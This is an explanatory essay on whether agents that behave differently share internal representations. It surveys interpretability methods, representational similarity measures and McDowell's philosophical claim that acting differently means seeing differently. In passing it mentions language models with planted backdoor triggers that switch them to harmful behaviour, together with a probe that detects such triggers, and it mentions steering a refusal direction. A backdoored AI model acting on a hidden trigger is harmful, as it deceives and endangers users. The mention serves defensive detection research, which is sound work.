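# Whether agents that act differently can share the same internal representation of a situation

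## Internal representations and how they are read

An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside an agent that carries information about something outside it. In an artificial neural network, this pattern is a set of numbers that anyone with full access to the network can record while it runs. When two agents act differently in the same situation, researchers can therefore examine both and ask whether they represent the situation differently or differ only in what they do with the same representation.

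Suppose two delivery robots receive the same camera image of ice across the path, and one stops while the other drives on. The second robot's network may not have distinguished the ice from wet paving. Or it may have distinguished the ice just as well as the first robot's network, and the robot drove on because its training rewarded punctuality above everything else. A bystander can't tell which happened, but an engineer would want to know because the two problems need different fixes.

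### From input to action

A neural network computes in layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe a network as a chain of functions in which the first layer takes the input and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. A layer contains some number D of neurons, and for a given input each neuron produces one number, its activation. Together, the D activations are the representation of that input at that layer. They form a vector, a point in a space of D dimensions, so we can measure how far apart two representations are and in which direction one differs from the other.

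Cutting a network after any layer divides it into two parts. The first part produces the representation, h, and the second part, the readout g, turns h into the output, g(h). The researcher chooses where to cut, so the question "does the network represent the ice?" is incomplete until someone names a layer.

A network that chooses actions typically outputs one score for each available action. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the agent either takes the highest-scoring action or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, including those that never come up. Someone who watches a robot stop once has seen one output of its policy in one situation.

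### What a transformer carries forward

Much of the evidence about representations comes from transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a running total. Each layer adds two updates to it:

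new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box* that attention is the only step that moves information between positions. For this, every position stores a key and a value in every layer. The match between a later token's "query" vector and a stored key determines how much of that position's value the token takes.

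The vector at the latest position is therefore only part of what determines the next word. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's state as the stored keys and values from every layer at every position so far, together with the final-layer vector at the current position. Earlier text affects later output only through this state. The network computes the keys and values at each position from the residual stream there, so a full record of the residual stream already contains their information, as *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues.

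Those stored states can retain information about earlier text even after that text's own stored states are gone. DeLise and Cromelin put a secret code into a prompt, followed it with filler text, and let the model keep stored states for only the latest 512 positions. They then asked for the code, with four candidate answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Mistral 7B still chose the right code in 97% of trials and Muse Glimmer 30B in 100% after the code's own stored state had gone, because later positions had absorbed the code while it was still available. In a control run, they discarded the stored states and recomputed the last 512 tokens from the raw text. Accuracy then fell to 24.4%, averaged over five models, as soon as the code had left the window. The effect varies a lot between models (the smallest, Qwen 0.5B, scored 32%), but where it is strong, a researcher who finds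 nothing in the activations at a single position has learned little about the agent as a whole.

### Probes

The simplest way to find out whether a robot's activations contain information about the ice is to train a classifier, called a probe, on them. The researcher runs the network on many pictures with and without ice, records the activation vector at some layer each time, and trains the probe to predict "ice" or "no ice" from that vector alone. The network itself stays fixed. A probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that the classes a network had learned to tell apart became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

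If a probe succeeds on new pictures, something in the activations predicts ice, but it may be only a correlate of ice, such as the flat grey light of a winter morning. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also warns that a sufficiently powerful classifier can produce a positive result through its own capacity. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that Hewitt and Liang devised: train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

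A probe's failure to find information is no more conclusive than its success. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Some of that structure was present in a form that the linear probes, which compute weighted sums, could not pick up well.

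The limit that matters most for the two robots is that a probe is no part of the network. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call it an external decoder, as distinct from the model's own readout, and their small worked example carries over to the ice. Let the representation be a single number Z, equal to 1 when there is ice and 0 when there is none. Let the readout give "drive on" a score of 0 and "stop" a score of Z − 2. Then "stop" scores −2 on clear ground and −1 on ice, and loses both times. A probe detects the ice without error and the robot never stops. Yet the ice did reach the scores, where a second probe could detect it equally well. If the robot drew its action at random from the softmax probabilities instead of taking the top score, it would stop about 12% of the time on clear ground and 27% of the time on ice. So a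 successful probe next to a bad action does not reveal where in the readout the information stopped mattering, or even that it stopped. (Experiments on language models have turned up real cases of a readable fact that the output does not reflect.)

Probes can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for language models with a planted trigger that switches them to harmful behaviour. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, and it can serve as an alarm whether or not the model itself uses the direction that the detector uses.

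### Sparse feature dictionaries

A probe can only detect properties that someone chose to look for. An algorithm can instead propose the properties. Examining neurons one at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each respond to one recognisable property of the input.

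The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are the directions (D no longer denotes the number of neurons), and z is a list of weights, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training uses no labels for the directions. Afterwards a person or another model inspects the inputs that give a direction its largest weights and labels it. If a direction gets a large weight on frozen puddles and black ice and hardly anywhere else, "ice" is a reasonable label. A variant, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for two networks at once.

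The evidence suggests that the labelled dictionary is not the network's own list of concepts. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same data from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features, although frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. General features can also fail to activate on cases they should cover. In one documented case, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word had absorbed part of its direction. A "slippery surface" feature could miss black ice for the same reason, and a comparison of the robots based on that feature would then be wrong.

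Failing to find a clean feature doesn't prove much, because the result may be due to the choice of layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or data (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also distinguishes features that people can interpret easily from units that the network computes with, since a feature may be the first without being the second. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that also influence behaviour. By that standard, the entries in a dictionary are only candidate features until someone tests whether they influence behaviour.

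### Interventions

Testing means changing the activations and watching the output. One method removes information. If a linear probe has found a direction w along which ice and no ice differ, the researcher subtracts from h its component along w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the readout continue from h′. If the robot that used to stop on ice now drives on, whatever lay along w contributed to stopping. If it still stops, the matter is open, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Steering runs the other way: the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to h and checks whether the behaviour shifts as predicted.

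Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change it. If the answer stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. The same swap between an icy and a dry picture would show whether the activation at a given layer can make a robot stop.

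Of the three methods, interventions come closest to showing what a network uses, and I think they deserve the most weight on that point, but they also have a weakness.

The network may never produce the altered activations by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, then patching together the first coordinate of (r, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues found shifts away from the natural range in three common intervention methods, and they note that some published experiments multiply feature values by up to fifteen.

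Such a shift is harmless if the later layers cancel it out. It is misleading if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because that pathway, rather than the mechanism the researcher proposed, can then produce the predicted change in output. Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected many of a model's errors by steering, but they do not conclude that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

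### Which two agents

Two agents may be separately trained networks, such as those controlling robots from different manufacturers. The order of neurons in each network is arbitrary, so the seventh neuron in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other, and a probe fitted to one will not generally work on the other. Comparing the networks requires measures that do not depend on neuron order, such as representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment.

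The two agents can also be one network before and after further training. They share a history and often much, but not all, of their internal geometry. Barez and colleagues caution that the direction for a feature can rotate during further training, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Ravulapalli and Chadha studied saved snapshots of language models during training, comparing a probe fitted once and then frozen with a probe refitted at each snapshot. The two probes gave different pictures of the later stages of training. When a frozen probe stops working, the network may still hold the information but encode it differently.

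The remaining case is one network given two different instructions, such as "arrive on time" and "take no risks". Comparison is easiest here because the weights are identical, so the same directions are available in both runs. But the instruction is itself an input that affects the activations, so the two runs will differ internally even if everything about the ice is the same.

### Total state and situation representation

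Because of that complication, this report uses two terms. An agent's total state is everything inside it that, together with its remaining computation, determines the probabilities of its next actions. In a transformer, this is the stored keys and values plus the current final-layer vector, as Oomerjee and colleagues describe. It includes information about the ice, the instruction, the progress of the delivery and any decision already under way. The situation representation is the part of the agent's internal state that carries information about the situation, in this case that there is ice, how far it extends and how steep the path is.

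It takes care to tell whether a direction in a model's activations represents the situation or the action. In work on refusal in language models, researchers average a model's activations over requests that it refuses and subtract the average over matched requests that it answers. The result is a direction that can be used to strongly raise or lower the rate of refusal. But most of the requests that a model refuses are harmful, so the direction could represent "this request is harmful", "refuse", or a mixture of the two. A probe for ice has the same problem if its training data come only from a robot that always stops on ice and never stops elsewhere, because "ice" and "about to stop" always occur together. To tell which one the probe detects, the researcher needs runs in which the robot drove onto the ice and runs in which it stopped on dry ground.

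## The philosophical claim that acting differently means seeing differently

Looking for what an agent registers about the ice, apart from its decision to stop, assumes that an agent could register the same thing and decide differently. The philosopher John McDowell argued that in one important kind of case this is impossible. On his account, a person who fails to do what a kind or courageous person would do does not see the situation exactly as that person would. If he is right, a bad choice is always evidence of how the chooser saw the situation.

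### McDowell's argument

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) defends the Socratic idea that virtue is knowledge. Its argument, which uses kindness as an example, runs roughly as follows.

1. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it, and does so for a reason: that the situation calls for it.
2. Nobody can act for that reason without being aware of it. So a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and awareness that comes from a reliable sensitivity is knowledge.
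3. This awareness is the person's whole reason. Someone who also needed an incentive, such as a good reputation, would not be acting out of kindness.
4. So the sensitivity fully explains the kind actions. But a virtue is, by definition, the state that explains the actions in which it shows. The virtue is therefore the sensitivity, and so it is a kind of knowledge.
5. If another person could have exactly the same perception and act otherwise, the perception would not fully explain the kind person's action. Kindness would then be the perception plus something else.
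6. So nobody who acts otherwise has exactly the same perception.

The last step is a contraposition. If everyone who sees the situation this way acts this way, then anyone who does not act this way does not see it this way. McDowell writes that anyone who identifies virtue with knowledge must deny "that a virtuous person's perception of a situation can be precisely matched" in someone who does not act virtuously.

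A person who always spared other people's feelings would sometimes ignore somebody's rights, so real kindness includes noticing when a right matters more than a feeling. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to recognise what situations require, rather than separate sensitivities. To perceive a situation as the virtuous person does, one must therefore register the same facts and also see which of them matters.

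McDowell's conclusion is narrower than "acting differently means seeing differently". It concerns how a virtuous person differs from someone who acts otherwise, and it leaves open how two people who both fall short of virtue might differ. It also applies only where virtue clearly requires something, a restriction that *Virtuous Construal* (Vigani, 2019) emphasises in defending McDowell.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "this awareness is the whole reason" to "the sensitivity fully explains the action". McDowell admits in a note that there is a gap. Two people can have the same reason and only one of them may act on it, perhaps because something in the other stops the reason from taking effect. Virtue would then be the sensitivity plus freedom from such obstructions. McDowell answers that an obstructing desire prevents the person from perceiving the situation clearly, rather than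 stopping a clear perception from leading to action. Much of the dispute is about which of these the desire does.

### The Humean alternative

The opposing view is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. It holds that an action needs both a belief and a separate desire, so a belief alone cannot move anyone to act. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, describes the theory as fairly standard in the philosophy of mind and names Michael Smith as its most prominent defender. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, argues that his arguments do not settle the matter in the Humeans' favour.

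Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, applies the theory to kindness. A kind person perceives that someone will suffer without help, and also wants people not to suffer. The desire motivates the kind person to help, and the perception directs that desire towards this particular sufferer. An unkind person can be in the same perceptual state and do nothing, because they lack the desire. In an earlier paper that Sinhababu quotes, McDowell calls what the two would share "a neutral conception of the facts". He denies that virtuous action comes from adding a desire to this conception.

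Humeans and Kantians agree that people who help want to help. According to Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, they disagree about what explains that desire. In his example, a driver stops to help a stranger push a car out of a snowbank. On the Humean account, she wants to help because she believes he needs it and has a standing concern for people in need, which came from her upbringing and not from reasoning. Kantians reply that grasping a reason can be enough to produce a new desire, and that anyone who isn't moved by moral reasons is irrational. McDowell sides with the Kantians against the Humean account of motivation, but he does not think that a person who lacks virtue must be irrational.

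So the question is whether the driver could have seen the situation in exactly the same way without that desire, and showing that she has the desire doesn't answer it.

### Three people and one friend

McDowell mentions a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Suppose three people, Anna, Ben and Carla, each face this choice. Anna stays with the friend gladly. Ben stays too, but all evening he has to fight the wish to leave. Carla sees that her friend needs her and judges that she ought to stay, but goes to the party anyway.

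Aristotle distinguished these three types of character. Anna is virtuous, Ben is only continent, or self-controlled, and Carla is incontinent. Philosophers now call Carla's condition weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgment of what would be best.

A Humean can easily explain the three cases by differences in desire. All three people believe that the friend is in trouble and that company would help. Anna has no strong desire that competes with her concern for the friend. Ben's concern is stronger than his desire for the party, and Carla's is weaker. Carla also believes that she ought to stay, but for the Humean this doesn't change what she does, because beliefs do not motivate by themselves. All three may perceive the evening in the same way.

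McDowell has to say that Carla's perception differs from Anna's. Socrates seems to have attributed such failures to ignorance, which oddly implies that Carla does not do wrong voluntarily. McDowell prefers a milder explanation that he finds in Aristotle. Carla does, in a way, see what Anna sees, and she doesn't leave by oversight, but her desire for the party clouds her appreciation of what she sees. He says the same about Ben, even though Ben does exactly what Anna does.

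The reason is a phenomenon he calls silencing. Suppose Anna had weighed the party against her friend's distress and found the distress weightier. McDowell sees no reason to deny that she would then feel some inclination to go to the party, in proportion to the weight she gave it. She would differ from Ben only in having a milder craving. To preserve a difference in kind, he holds that Anna does not weigh the party at all. Her perception of her friend's need silences the party's appeal, so that in this situation it gives her no reason to leave. She can still care about parties, just as a courageous person still cares about survival but in the moment does not see the danger as a reason to run away.

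Given McDowell's description of Anna's view, it is hard to see how someone could share it and still feel drawn to the party. Ben and Carla both feel drawn to the party, so neither fully shares Anna's view.

Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, finds three claims in the idea of silencing: Anna has no desire to leave, nothing in fact counts in favour of leaving, and she judges that leaving has no value on this occasion. Whether anything counts in favour of leaving is a question for ethics, but the other two claims are about Anna's psychology, and many philosophers find them hard to believe. Vigani quotes Simon Blackburn's complaint that silencing suggests a "god-like nature" that nobody has. She also discusses Jeffrey Seidman's example of a shopkeeper who can save his business only by being dishonest. If he stays honest and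 closes the shop, he seems to have lost something.

Vigani answers that silencing operates only in deliberation. The honest shopkeeper may mourn his shop, as long as he does not treat its closing as a reason to cheat. Haug thinks this compromise is unstable. Someone who mourns a loss caused by honesty will, being human, probably also feel some temptation to avoid that loss, and then virtue and self-control differ only in degree. *Virtue and Continence* (Liberti, 2022) instead defends a cognitive difference between the two. If Haug is right, Anna's and Ben's views of the evening probably also differ only in degree, and a small difference may explain little.

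Comparing Ben with Carla raises a further difficulty. Both have a clouded view and both want to go to the party, yet one stays and the other leaves. McDowell could say that Carla's view is cloudier, but his argument doesn't require it. Someone who accepts everything he says about Anna can still give the Humean explanation of how Ben and Carla differ, which is that their desires differ in strength.

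Humeans can also explain silencing. Sinhababu suggests that people stop weighing an option when they know they won't take it. A lecturer who has to supervise an exam may think wistfully of a party that evening without considering whether to skip the exam, much as he would think of a party on another continent. Moral considerations can disappear from deliberation in the same way. Sinhababu recalls eating sausages without weighing animal suffering against the taste, although he knew about the suffering and thought it bad. On this account, silencing isn't evidence that someone sees a situation correctly. Vigani, too, accepts that a thoroughly vicious person might experience silencing.

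### Whether the claim is true by definition

Suppose Carla can describe her friend's distress as fully as Anna can. She correctly predicts how the night will go if nobody stays, and she can explain why staying matters more than the party, but she leaves anyway.

McDowell accepts that people can appreciate a reason without any distortion and still act against it. His claim is only about the special view that Anna has, and he holds that anyone who genuinely has this view will necessarily act on it. Carla's departure is therefore enough to show that she lacked it, however well she does on every other test. One can object that this makes the claim true by definition, because "seeing the situation as a virtuous person does" now partly means "being moved by it to act". A Humean could accept the claim in that sense, since a state that includes being moved includes a desire.

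Ben's case is a partial defence of McDowell. Ben acts as Anna does but lacks her view, so the criterion for sharing it can't simply be what a person does. It also includes whether the party still attracts him. But attraction to the party is a desire, and the Humean thinks desires are separate from perceptions, so this alone will not persuade the Humean.

McDowell's remarks on salience provide a more substantial defence. He concedes, for the sake of argument, that merely being aware that a friend is in trouble may not move anyone who lacks a concern for friends. Wallace points out that this part of the explanation fits the Humean pattern. But it doesn't explain why one concern took effect rather than another. Suppose Wallace's driver had been taking a badly injured friend to hospital when she saw the car in the snowbank. The same belief and concern could still explain her stopping, but stopping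 would now be wrong. A virtuous driver would see her friend's injury as the fact that matters, which McDowell calls the salient fact.

He argues that seeing the right fact as salient depends on a person's whole conception of how to live. Nobody can write that conception down as rules or fully understand it apart from how the person sees particular situations. If he is right, a critic cannot remove the desire from Anna's view and be left with a neutral perception of salience.

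Wallace is not convinced by McDowell's case against the Humeans. He thinks Humeans can treat the conception of how to live as a higher-order desire that regulates the others, and can accept that applying a general principle takes judgment. Sinhababu adds that the lack of complete rules for how to live is poor evidence for a special kind of perception. Nobody can give complete rules for which foods are delicious either, because our tastes are so many and complex.

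Sinhababu also offers a Humean explanation of salience, in which desire directs attention. A hungry person's attention goes to ripe strawberries as a kind person's goes to a pedestrian with a broken leg. Delay makes both impatient, and both respond more strongly when the food or the suffering is vivid. Someone who has just eaten, or who is callous, attends to other things. McDowell needs desire to explain hunger anyway, so Sinhababu finds it simpler to explain kindness by desire as well.

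The Humeans have the stronger case here, though it is not decisive. McDowell's argument establishes that if virtue is nothing more than a perceptual sensitivity, then Carla cannot have Anna's perception, but it gives no independent evidence that Carla perceives less well. McDowell himself presents his remarks on incontinence as showing only that the problem is no reason to dismiss the thesis out of hand.

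### If a conception of a situation were measurable

Vigani offers a psychological account of "seeing the situation", though not as an interpretation of McDowell. She proposes that the salient fact is a construal, a brief label that a person arrives at by attending to some features of a situation, then interpreting and categorising them. Suppose a man drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. A virtuous woman behind him construes this as a chance to help, while a vicious one construes it as a chance to enrich herself, although both seem to know the same details. People like Ben and Carla are drawn to both construals.

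Suppose a researcher could record how Anna, Ben and Carla represent the evening. On either theory, their total states will differ unless chance alone explains their different choices. Comparing their situation representations is more informative, but the two sides disagree about what belongs in those. A Humean will want to leave out how strongly the friend's need attracts each person. For McDowell, leaving that out may discard the perception in dispute.

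The Humean theory implies that the three can represent their friend's need in exactly the same way and still choose differently, but not that they usually will. If desire directs attention, as Sinhababu holds, Carla may have spent the phone call thinking about the party. A measured difference between her representation and Anna's would therefore not refute the theory, but one exact match followed by different choices would strongly support it.

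If McDowell's thesis is read as a claim about measurements, Anna's representation cannot exactly match Ben's or Carla's. Carla's could still include the friend's distress. On Vigani's account, people like Ben and Carla focus on more features than Anna does, so the researcher should find the distress in all three representations, and the attractions of the party also prominent in Ben's and Carla's. But a Humean can expect the same pattern, so finding it would not settle the dispute, even if experiments confirm that goals shape representations.

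A more telling test would be to change what Carla wants and check whether her representation of the evening changes too. If her desires can vary freely while everything that could count as her view of the situation stays fixed, the two are separable, as Humeans maintain. McDowell, by contrast, holds that perceptions of salience "resist decomposition" into awareness and appetite. Observing Carla's choices can't replace this test, because different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same choices.

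McDowell might well reject the whole experiment. In *Virtue and Reason* he borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which a pupil learns to add 2 and, after 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. Any finite run of correct answers is compatible with a later departure like this. McDowell concludes that positing a psychological mechanism behind the correct answers explains nothing, because those answers are the only evidence for it. Part of this objection does not apply to a direct recording, since the researcher does not infer the recorded state from behaviour. McDowell also accepts that physiology could give good grounds for predicting what the pupil will write. But he imagines a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 as expected while feeling that mere habit has taken over, and he denies that what the pupil writes is all there is to such a case.

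His other reason is that identifying the right state requires understanding how a virtuous person sees the situation. Only someone who shares that outlook, or can at least enter into it, can have this understanding, and no instrument can supply it. Some philosophers deny that perceptions of salience are genuinely cognitive because they depend on human emotions, and McDowell suspects them of "philistine scientism". On his view, no match that a researcher might find would refute his thesis. But his view also means that Carla's departure gives no reason to expect her brain to carry less information about her friend's distress than Anna's does.

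## What it takes for two representations to be the same

A researcher checking whether Anna and Carla see the evening alike would first have to decide how closely two recordings must agree to count as the same. Researchers comparing networks have to make the same decision, because the networks' activations hardly ever match number for number. Klabunde and colleagues call two representations equivalent when a transformation from an agreed set, such as the rotations, turns one into the other. The choice of set depends on the purpose of the comparison.

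Five standards matter here. From strictest to loosest, two agents can have

1. the same total state,
2. the same vectors at one layer,
3. the same geometry, so that one agent's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's,
4. vectors that predict each other through a linear map,
5. the same facts readable by a probe.

### Equal states, equal readouts and chance

Let s be an agent's total state and g its readout, here everything that the agent still has to compute from s. Then

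action probabilities = softmax(g(s)).

If two agents have the same total state s and the same readout function g, they have the same action probabilities, because a function gives only one result for each input. So if two agents act differently in the same situation, their total states differ, their readouts differ, or random sampling produced different actions.

Chance alone can make identical agents act differently. The robot in an earlier example stops on ice about 27% of the time. Two exact copies of it, each drawing its own action once, would act differently on about 39% of icy paths. From then on their states would differ too, because each robot's next camera image depends on what it has just done. To rule chance out, a researcher can repeat the situation many times and compare how often each agent takes each action, or make both agents always take the top-scoring action.

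Klabunde and colleagues similarly conclude that when two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference.

Two numbers, hazard and value, can describe a situation. (1,1) means something is dangerous and worth having, (0,1) means it is safe and worth having, and (1,0) means it is dangerous and worthless. Agents A and B both store the two numbers unchanged, and each acts when its score is positive.

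- A's score is value − 2 × hazard, which gives −1, 1 and −2.
- B's score is value − 0.5 × hazard, which gives 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

A and B behave alike in (0,1) and in (1,0). In (1,1), B acts and A doesn't, although B's representation contains the hazard exactly as A's does. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from B's action that B had missed the hazard. The two agents differ one layer later, because their scores are also activations. The claim that they represent the situation identically therefore holds only for the layer before the scores.

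Two separately trained networks can differ like this, in the readout alone. One network under two instructions cannot, because its weights stay the same. If its action probabilities change with the instruction, its total state must have changed. But the change may be confined to the part that holds the instruction. Let a single network store a third number, c, for the caution that its instruction demands, and let it score value − c × hazard. With c = 2 it acts like A and with c = 0.5 like B, and both times it stores the same hazard and the same value. (Whether a language model in two roles separates the situation from the instruction this neatly is a matter for experiment.)

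Two runs of a transformer can have the same vector at one layer and position but different total states, because their stored keys and values may differ.

### The same geometry

Since separately trained networks have no common order of neurons, researchers usually compare relations between situations instead of the vectors themselves. Put the activations into a matrix R with one row per situation. The representational similarity matrix, or RSM, has the entries

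S_ij = s(R_i, R_j),

where s is some measure of how similar two rows are. If s is the inner product, the whole matrix is S = RRᵀ. For A and B it is

| | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1,1)** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **(0,1)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **(1,0)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When two layers have the same number of neurons and the same matrix of inner products (RSM), their vectors are equal up to a rotation or reflection. The RSM determines how the points are arranged relative to one another but not their orientation, which a readout depends on.

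Agent C rotates each of A's vectors by 90 degrees, from (a,b) to (−b,a), and keeps A's readout weights, −2 for the first number and 1 for the second. It stores (−1,1), (−1,0) and (0,1) for the three situations. Its RSM is the same as A's, but its scores are 3, 2 and 1, so it acts every time, even when there is danger and nothing of value, where neither A nor B acts. C has lost no information, but its second number now represents the hazard, and its readout still gives that number the weight meant for value.

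Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, turns the comparison of two RSMs into a single score:

RSA(R, R′) = corr(v(S), v(S′)),

where v lists the entries below the diagonal. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, use distances between responses in place of similarities. Because the method needs no match between individual units, they can compare a model with a brain region, or one species with another.

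RSA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling when the RSM contains inner products or distances. If it compares RSMs by rank correlation, it also ignores any change that preserves the order of the similarities. The original version of RSA filled the RSM with Pearson correlations between activation patterns, and Klabunde and colleagues list that version as sensitive to rotation. A Pearson correlation first subtracts each pattern's average over the neurons, and rotating the vectors changes that average. Two studies that both report "RSA" may therefore have used different standards of sameness.

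The other common score is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. First subtract from each column of R and R′ its mean over the situations. Then

CKA(R, R′) = ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred RSMs, if we read each as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and a constant shift of all the vectors. A, B and C all score 1 with one another.

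CKA and RSA also don't measure how a task is divided among individual neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, they added a training term that pushed individual neurons to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Average CKA was 0.976 both between ordinary networks and between ordinary and specialised ones. RSA was also nearly the same for the two comparisons (0.958 and 0.961). But a measure that compares how the neurons' response profiles are organised fell from 0.958 between ordinary networks to 0.502 between ordinary and specialised ones.

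The two groups also behaved differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary networks got 31.8% right and the specialised ones 28.2%. That gap is small and appeared on images unlike the training data. Still, an RSM covers only the inputs used to compute it, so even a perfect match doesn't show how the networks handle other inputs.

### Linear prediction in both directions

A looser standard asks only whether a linear map can turn each agent's vectors into the other's. The score is the share of variance that the best map W explains, again for centred data:

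R²(R → R′) = 1 − min_W ‖R′ − RW‖² / ‖R′‖².

This standard ignores both rotation and stretching along particular directions. Suppose agent D stores the value and ten times the hazard, and its readout multiplies the stored hazard by −0.2. D's scores equal A's in every possible situation, and dividing its stored hazard by ten turns its vectors into A's. But D's geometry is different because the hazard now dominates every comparison. Its CKA with A is only 0.80, and its RSA (inner products and a Pearson correlation) is 0.51. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states that unadjusted RSA and CKA are sensitive to unequal scaling of the axes and to duplicated and redundant features. It also cites correlations across a collection of models: 0.73 between a linear-prediction score and RSA, 0.67 between that score and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. The measures often agree on which models are alike,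 but they may disagree about a particular pair.

Researchers disagree about whether stretching should count as a difference. Klabunde and colleagues report Raghu's argument that it shouldn't, since a following linear layer could undo any invertible linear map without changing what the network does. Kornblith objected that such maps do affect training. He also pointed out that if they are ignored, all representations of full rank count as equivalent when there are more neurons than inputs. The example with three situations has a similar weakness, because a linear map plus a shift can carry any three points that aren't on one line to any other three points. Linear prediction therefore means little unless it also succeeds on situations that weren't used to fit the map.

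Prediction can also work in only one direction. Agent E keeps only one number, value − 2 × hazard, and acts when it is positive. A's vectors predict this number perfectly, but it explains only 73% of the variance in A's vectors because E merges value and hazard, which A keeps separate.

### The same readable facts

E still passes the loosest standard, at least in the three situations, where it stores −1, 1 and −2. A probe that outputs "hazard" whenever the number is below 0 is always right, and so is one that outputs "valuable" whenever the number is above −1.5. Judged by these probes, E contains the same facts as A.

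If we add a safe and worthless situation, (0,0), E stores 0 for it. E's numbers in ascending order are then −2, −1, 0 and 1, which stand for worthless, valuable, worthless and valuable situations. No single threshold can separate the valuable situations from the worthless ones, although a probe with several thresholds could. A linear probe still works for A. Whether A and E contain the same readable facts therefore depends on the situations tested and the kind of probe.

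Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this dependence explicit. They measure how much a representation Z reveals about a fact Y to a predictor from some family V, such as the linear predictors:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

Here H_V is the lowest average prediction loss any predictor in the family can reach, without Z in the first term and with Z in the second. They apply the same idea to reconstructing one representation from another, and prove that enlarging the family never lowers the similarity score. Two representations can be equivalent for a nonlinear predictor even if they are different for a linear one.

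Whether two representations are the same depends on the facts being predicted as much as on the predictors. If two representations are equally informative about a detailed question, they are equally informative about any coarser question whose answer follows from the detailed one. The reverse isn't always true, since two agents may both represent that a path is dangerous while only one represents that the danger is ice. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on image classifiers with 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. Similarity was at least as high for the coarse classes as for the fine ones, with rare exceptions that they attributed to noise.

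The five agents compare as follows.

| Agent | Stored for (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) | Score | Acts in | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) | second − 2 × first | (0,1) | 1 |
| B | (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) | second − 0.5 × first | (1,1), (0,1) | 1 |
| C | (−1,1), (−1,0), (0,1) | second − 2 × first | all three | 1 |
| D | (10,1), (0,1), (10,0) | second − 0.2 × first | (0,1) | 0.80 |
| E | −1, 1, −2 | the stored number | (0,1) | 0.93 |

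B and C match A's geometry perfectly but act differently from A, while D and E act exactly as A does without matching its geometry. E gets a higher CKA than D, although D keeps the hazard and the value apart and E doesn't. The agents were built to make this point, so they aren't evidence of how often trained networks turn out this way. But they do show that equal geometry doesn't guarantee equal action, which *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) also proves for linear networks.

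### What a readout could extract and what it does

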